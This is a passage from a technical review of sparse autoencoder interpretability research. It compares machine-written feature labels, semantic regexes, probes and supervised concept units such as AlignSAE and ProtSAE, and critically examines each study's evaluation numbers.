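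To test the descriptions, the researchers had Claude use them to predict each feature's highest activation on each protein in a separate group. The median correlation with the real values was 0.72. A description's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (r = 0.11), so the descriptions were useful for many features that had no good match in the concept set.

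However, the two methods were not independent. Claude received Swiss-Prot's information about the proteins both when it wrote the descriptions and when it made the predictions, including text that the researchers couldn't turn into concepts for matching. For example, Claude described the glycosyltransferase feature f/9046 as detecting enzymes that use a particular kind of sugar-carrying molecule. For most of the proteins that activated the feature, the only evidence of this was in Swiss-Prot's text. If the text for a new protein mentioned the same enzyme group, Claude could predict a high activation without recognising anything in the sequence.

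The result is still good evidence that free text can express curated knowledge more flexibly than a fixed list of concepts can. It doesn't show that a language model could have named the features without the curators' work. Repeating the test with only the amino acid sequences would help show whether it could.

The prediction task was also easier than concept matching in one respect, because Claude predicted only one number per protein. A description of the right protein family could score well without specifying where in the protein the feature fires, whereas Swiss-Prot matching measures precision at every amino acid. Equal scores, such as the correlation of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.72, would therefore not mean that the two kinds of label were equally good.

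### Inputs that a language model can't read

Machine labelling requires a model that can interpret the examples. For the AlphaEarth satellite embeddings, Benson and colleagues used maps instead. A language model could examine an aerial photograph of each pixel's location, but the photograph might not show the soil type or climate that a feature responds to.

Models that read images can label features when the examples are ordinary pictures. Meissen and colleagues tested this on artificial faces, tissue slides and satellite images. GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each SAE feature, then used the label to predict which new images would activate the feature. In the best settings, the average F1 was 67% for faces, 70% for tissue and 71% for satellite images, compared with about 50% for guessing.

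The team also tested GPT-4.1 on known facial attributes, using directions they had trained to detect each one. The machine-written labels scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the correct names. GPT-4.1 can therefore name a visible concept well if the direction tracks it closely. The lower scores for SAE features may reflect features with less clear meanings, worse labels or both.

In medicine, a general-purpose model may not be reliable enough to read the images. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes features from a model that takes in both chest X-rays and text. The team gave GPT-4o only the text, because other research had raised doubts about how well such models understand chest X-rays. They obtained descriptions for 16,299 of the 16,384 features, but that doesn't show the descriptions are accurate. If a feature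 responded to a detail in the X-ray that the text didn't mention, GPT-4o could only describe what the texts had in common. X-rays on which radiologists had marked the findings could be used to test directly whether a feature responds to a particular finding.

### Machine-written labels with fixed rules

Some researchers let a language model write the label but restrict the form it can take. Boggust and colleagues developed a small language for this, which they call semantic regexes after the search patterns that programmers use. It has three basic parts:

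- A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue".

A label can combine these parts in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or limit the pattern to a context such as politics. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a time followed by "p.m.".

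On most tests, semantic regexes were about as accurate as free-text labels, and they were more consistent. The researchers labelled the same features several times, using different samples of activating texts. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for free-text labels in the style of Bills and colleagues and 0.0% for those in the style of Paulo and colleagues. The test covered only five features per layer of GPT-2 small. It also counted two free-text labels as different even if they meant the same thing, so it exaggerates how much their content changed.

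The shorter form helped people too. Boggust and colleagues asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that should activate a feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. For nine of the 12 features, participants did at least as well with the semantic regex as with free text. One free-text description said that "expected to" often indicates anticipation, so a participant thought the feature wouldn't fire on a sentence that only contained the phrase. But short labels can leave out too much. The field "musician" described a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, and a reader could wrongly expect it to fire on "guitarist".

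Semantic regexes standardize the grammar of labels but not the vocabulary. A language model can still choose between "musician" and "singer", and two thirds of the labels were not identical. This makes SAEs harder to compare by their labels than with a fixed concept set.

A short list of categories is more restrictive. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026), a language model writes a free-text label for each feature and also assigns a category, such as entity, topic or syntax. If the examples have no clear common thread, the model can mark the feature as "Unlabelable" instead of inventing a pattern. The categories can still be doubtful. The model classed one feature as "Rosetta & Rose Entities", but the two examples Shin and Kim show are about software called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont. The feature may respond to the letters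 at the start of the names.

People can use a category list fairly consistently. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE features into categories and agreed on 84.2% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 out of a maximum of 1. However, both experts saw GPT-4o's suggestions before choosing, so they may have agreed on some features because they followed the same suggestion.

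## If the concepts are known, why not train for them directly?

The labelled examples used to score features against a concept set could instead be used to train a probe for each concept. Training fits the probe's weights on all the numbers in an activation to one concept, whereas the autoencoder learns its feature directions without labels. Probes therefore usually detect a listed concept better than any single feature, as Klotz and colleagues found for birds and everyday objects.

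### How SAEs compare with simpler methods

Peng and colleagues discuss two large comparisons from 2025. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of the text and another on an SAE's code. They also tested scarce data, unbalanced classes and faulty labels. The SAE classifier did not perform better than the other in any of these settings, even though it could combine many features, unlike a search for the best single match.

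Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. The results suggest that this loss outweighs any benefit from concepts being easier for a simple classifier to detect in a sparse code.

The other comparison is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests both detection and steering, which means changing a model's output towards a chosen concept. For each of 500 concepts, a language model writes texts with and without the concept. Peng and colleagues report that four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did. These included logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

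To steer with the SAE, the researchers took the feature that best predicted a concept and raised that feature's activation while the model answered a question. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the question is where to go today, a good answer has to be fluent, suggest somewhere to go and mention the bridge. Fine-tuning the model on answers that contain the concept and asking for the concept in the prompt both worked better than the SAE.

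Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, and their SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, on the same steering benchmark. Much of the SAEs' earlier deficit therefore seems to come from how the features were chosen and labelled. The result supports using labelled data to name features, but it concerns steering and doesn't change the detection results.

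### Known concepts and unknown answers

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that these results concern only tasks where the researcher specifies the concept at the start, such as detection and steering. In their view, SAEs are more useful when the concept is what the researcher is trying to find.

One of their examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on text embeddings of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example, that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

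In another example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the second would end in "rabbit". Right after the first line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed it. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

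An unreliable feature also does less harm in this kind of work. Once a feature has suggested a hypothesis about headlines, researchers can annotate the headlines for the concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that missed half the relevant headlines would be a bad detector, but here the annotations would correct for the misses.

A curated concept set can keep this advantage, because even a list of familiar concepts can produce an unexpected answer. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question. A psychologist, for example, may be very familiar with surprise without knowing that it predicts clicks.

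With 400 annotated concepts, a researcher could train 400 probes without an SAE, run them on the headlines and see which ones predict engagement. Matching is usually defended as having a different purpose, to interpret a dictionary learned without the labels. That defence holds only if there is a reason to interpret the dictionary.

There are at least two reasons to match SAE features to known concepts instead of training probes for those concepts. The first is to name a feature that has turned up in an analysis, as the rabbit feature did. A rabbit probe could show that the activations contain information about rabbits, but not what that feature responds to. The second is to learn which human concepts emerge from training without labels. If a match beats those in a control SAE, it is informative because the labels had no influence on the feature. A probe is the better tool for someone who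 just wants to find every text about dogs.

### Giving each concept its own unit

A further option is to build the concept set into the SAE. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, reserve one unit, which they call a slot, for each listed concept and leave the other features free. They first train the SAE in the ordinary way and then continue with three additional losses:

- A binding loss rewards the slot for the correct concept when it is more active than the other slots.
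- A decorrelation loss penalises free features whose activity rises and falls with a slot's.
- A value loss rewards slots whose activations help to predict the answer to the question.

The main test used GPT-2, fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The six concepts were the things a question could ask about: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The SAE had six slots and 10,000 free features.

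To measure how widely a concept is spread over features, Yang and colleagues define its effective number of features. Let *A*<sub>c,k</sub> be the average activation of feature *k* on examples of concept *c*. Dividing by the total gives each feature's share, and the measure is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$B_{c,k} = \frac{A_{c,k}}{\sum_j A_{c,j}}, \qquad \text{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k}\,\ln B_{c,k}\Big)$$

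The effective number is 10 if ten features have equal shares of the activation, and about 1.4 if one feature has 90% and another has 10%. In the SAE trained without labels, the effective number ranged from hundreds to thousands per concept. After the supervised phase, it was about 1.

This comparison probably exaggerates the change. The paper's printed formula sums over only the six slots, so it could not produce the ordinary SAE's figure in the hundreds, which must cover far more features. If the figure for AlignSAE covers only the slots, it omits anything about the concept that remains in the 10,000 free features. The measure also counts features that aren't specific to the concept. For example, a feature that fires on every question mark would add to the effective number for all six concepts.

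Other results show more directly that the slots work. In the seventh of GPT-2's 12 layers, the correct slot was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of questions with new wording. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time. The slots also affected the model's answers. When the team amplified the "university" slot during a question about someone's birth date, the model named the person's university instead. Such swaps succeeded 84.7% of the time in the paper's detailed results, though its abstract gives 94.8%. Without the decorrelation loss, the rate was under 5%.

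The method has drawbacks. The reconstruction error in the seventh layer was over 1,000 times the error in the first layer, where the slots hardly worked. Activations differ between layers, so this doesn't isolate the effect of supervision. An ordinary SAE on the same layer would be a better comparison. The decorrelation loss may also make it harder to discover concepts the list leaves out. For example, a free feature for religious universities would tend to fire when the "university" slot does, so training would discourage it.

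The binding loss also assumes that each example has exactly one concept. That suits questions about a single fact, but a typical paragraph contains many concepts.

### Replacing weak features

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues removed part of a trained SAE before adding concept units. They worked mainly with an SAE of 65,536 features for a CLIP image encoder. They named the features with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a feature's activations over many images with CLIP's scores for each word on the same images. They used the best-matching word's similarity as the feature's interpretability score.

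To test steerability, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked it to say in one word what the image showed. They set one feature to a high value and measured how close the answer's meaning was to the feature's name. For example, the feature named "dishwasher" led to the answer "dishwasher", while the one named "rubble" led to "shadow".

Only 19% of the features scored above average for both interpretability and steerability, partly because the cutoffs were averages. About 39% were above average for interpretability and 44% for steerability, so about 17% would be above average for both if the two were unrelated. A feature that matches a word well is therefore only slightly more likely than others to steer the model towards it.

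The team also counted how many concepts in several word lists had a feature:

| Concept set | Concepts | Share with a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 96% |
| Concepts for ImageNet classes (VLG-CBM) | 4,729 | 73% |
| Concepts for ImageNet classes (DECIDER) | 7,827 | 55% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 28% |

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that an ordinary SAE can't be relied on to include the concepts a user wants. They seem to count a concept as included if it is the closest name for some feature, however poor the match. If so, it is unsurprising that 96% of Broden's concepts are counted, since the SAE has 55 times as many features as Broden has concepts. In the longest list, many words are near-synonyms that could name the same feature, so a word can go uncounted even when the SAE includes the concept.

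The new SAE keeps the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and adds a unit for each concept in the user's list that those features don't cover. The added units need no human annotation because they are trained to match CLIP's scores for the concept words. Across three downstream models, the new SAE scored 32.1% higher on interpretability and 14.5% higher on steerability.

The scores for LLaVA show where the improvement comes from. Steerability here is the version in which all other units are set to zero.

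| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Whole new SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The retained features alone score almost the same as the whole new SAE, so nearly all of the gain comes from discarding low-scoring features rather than improving them. The added units score highest on interpretability, but the evaluation favours them because they were trained with one CLIP model and graded with another. Their clearest benefit is adding concepts the SAE lacked.

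Pruning made the reconstruction worse, and the added units largely repaired it. Classifying ImageNet photographs from the reconstructions was 73.8% accurate, compared with 74.1% for the original SAE. Discovery suffers more, because the team discarded more than half of the features. A feature for a concept that wasn't on the list would tend to get a low interpretability score, so pruning removes some of the features most likely to represent something new.

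### A probe inside the SAE

*ProtSAE*, by Liu, Lei and colleagues, uses annotations throughout training, in this case for ESM2-15B, a very large protein language model. The concepts come mainly from protein function annotations in Swiss-Prot. A linear classifier, effectively a probe, predicts each concept from the activations. Each concept unit's encoder vector must point in the same direction as the classifier's weights for that concept, so only its length can change to improve reconstruction.

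The training also uses logical relations between concepts. For example, any protein that binds iron ions also binds metal ions, so the classifier learns to make predictions consistent with that relation. Several concept units can be correct for the same protein, unlike the slots in AlignSAE.

The team compared the methods on predicting protein functions. *F*<sub>max</sub> is the best F-score at any threshold, AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, and AUC is the benchmark's version of AUROC. The values are averages over three sets of functions.

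| Method | *F*<sub>max</sub> | AUPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

The ordinary SAE does much worse than the probe on every measure, which supports the original objection. ProtSAE does better than the probe on two measures and worse on the third. We would expect the two to perform similarly, since ProtSAE contains a probe. Supervision therefore recovers the accuracy that an ordinary SAE loses, but these results don't show that sparse features detect known concepts better than probes do.

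The team also looked for the features that best matched each of 15 concepts, and the ones from ProtSAE had clearly higher F1 scores than the ones from ordinary SAEs. For each concept, half of the test proteins had it. On such a set, a feature that fires on every protein has an F1 of 0.67, so these scores are higher than they would be on proteins in general.

Reconstruction was about as good as in ordinary SAEs, but keeping the concepts clean made it slightly worse than it could have been. When the team let the reconstruction loss change the classifier's weights, reconstruction improved slightly but the AUC fell sharply. The SAE also tended to reconstruct activations from the free features and made little use of the concept units. So whenever the classifier predicted a concept, the team raised that concept unit's activation to at least the average of the free features. The concept units' reliable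 contribution to the reconstruction is partly a result of this rule.

### Human concepts as a reference

Labels can also be used to evaluate an SAE without changing it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first predict a list of human concepts, such as "striped wing", and then choose an answer using only those predictions. Both methods learn a set of directions in the activation space. The points that can be reached by adding positive amounts of these directions form a cone.

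In two dimensions, for example, the directions north and east form a cone that contains northeast but not west, because reaching west would require a negative amount of east. The team's hypothesis is that a good SAE's cone contains the directions of the human concepts, or comes close to them, and needs only a few features for each. With *v* for a concept's direction and *d*<sub>j</sub> for the decoder vector of feature *j*, they look for the amounts α<sub>j</sub> that minimise

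$$\Big\|v - \sum_j \alpha_j d_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0$$

The second term favours small amounts and few features. The team's coverage score is the total squared length of these approximations divided by the total squared length of the concept directions. The concept coverage discussed earlier instead counts concepts with a matching feature. The team also uses *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction, to measure how well the SAE's activations predict the bottleneck model's concept scores.

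A check with untrained SAEs shows why the geometry alone isn't enough. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Image model | SAE | Coverage | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2 | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2 | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 |

The random SAEs have far higher coverage because their directions point all over the space, so some combination comes close to almost any concept. The SAEs in these experiments had twice as many features as the activation space has dimensions. With that many random directions, the cone has a 50% chance of filling the space, and with many more it almost certainly does. For dictionaries as large as InterPLM's, with 32 features per dimension, a random cone would contain every possible concept. Rocchi and colleagues therefore advise against relying on coverage alone.

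The very low coverage of the trained SAEs is also hard to interpret. Their activations predict the human concepts well, so the information is present. But a bottleneck model's directions are weights for detecting a concept, while an SAE's decoder vector is what a feature adds to the reconstruction, and the two can differ even for the same concept. If stripes usually appear with feathers, a good stripe detector may subtract evidence of feathers, but the decoder vector of a stripe feature would not need to.

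Rocchi and colleagues treat the human concepts as a partial reference. An SAE may have many valid features that aren't on the list, so they don't expect it to match the bottleneck model completely. They found that SAEs with more active features recovered more of the human concepts, but their individual features matched single concepts less closely. No type of SAE was best on every measure.

### What a supervised unit shows

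Supervised training assigns each listed concept a named unit in advance. Nobody has to search thousands of features for a match, so chance matches largely disappear. The unit may still fail on new examples. In a larger test of AlignSAE with 91 concepts, the most active unit was correct for 98.7% of the training examples but only 75.7% of examples with new wording or people.

Supervision doesn't show that the model itself represents the concept as a single unit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training creates the pairing of slots and concepts. A slot can also identify a concept perfectly but have little control over what the model does with it. In their harder test, questions combined two of 20 relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The correct slot was always the most active, but amplifying a different slot changed the answer as intended in only 7.9%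 of cases, compared with at most about 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. The team suggests that the model draws on information from earlier words, which a change at one position can't redirect.

An invented concept would make a useful control. If someone merged "birth date" and "employer" into one category and trained a slot for it, the slot would probably work well, because the activations distinguish both kinds of question from the rest. But that wouldn't show that GPT-2 has a concept of "birth date or employer". Like a probe, a supervised slot shows only that a concept can be read from the activations.

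A feature in an ordinary SAE forms without the labels, so its match with a concept provides different evidence than a supervised unit does. This is a reason to match the features first and add supervised units only for the missing concepts, as Kulkarni and colleagues do. Users then get a unit for every concept on their list, and if the two groups are recorded separately, they can still see which concepts the SAE learned without labels.
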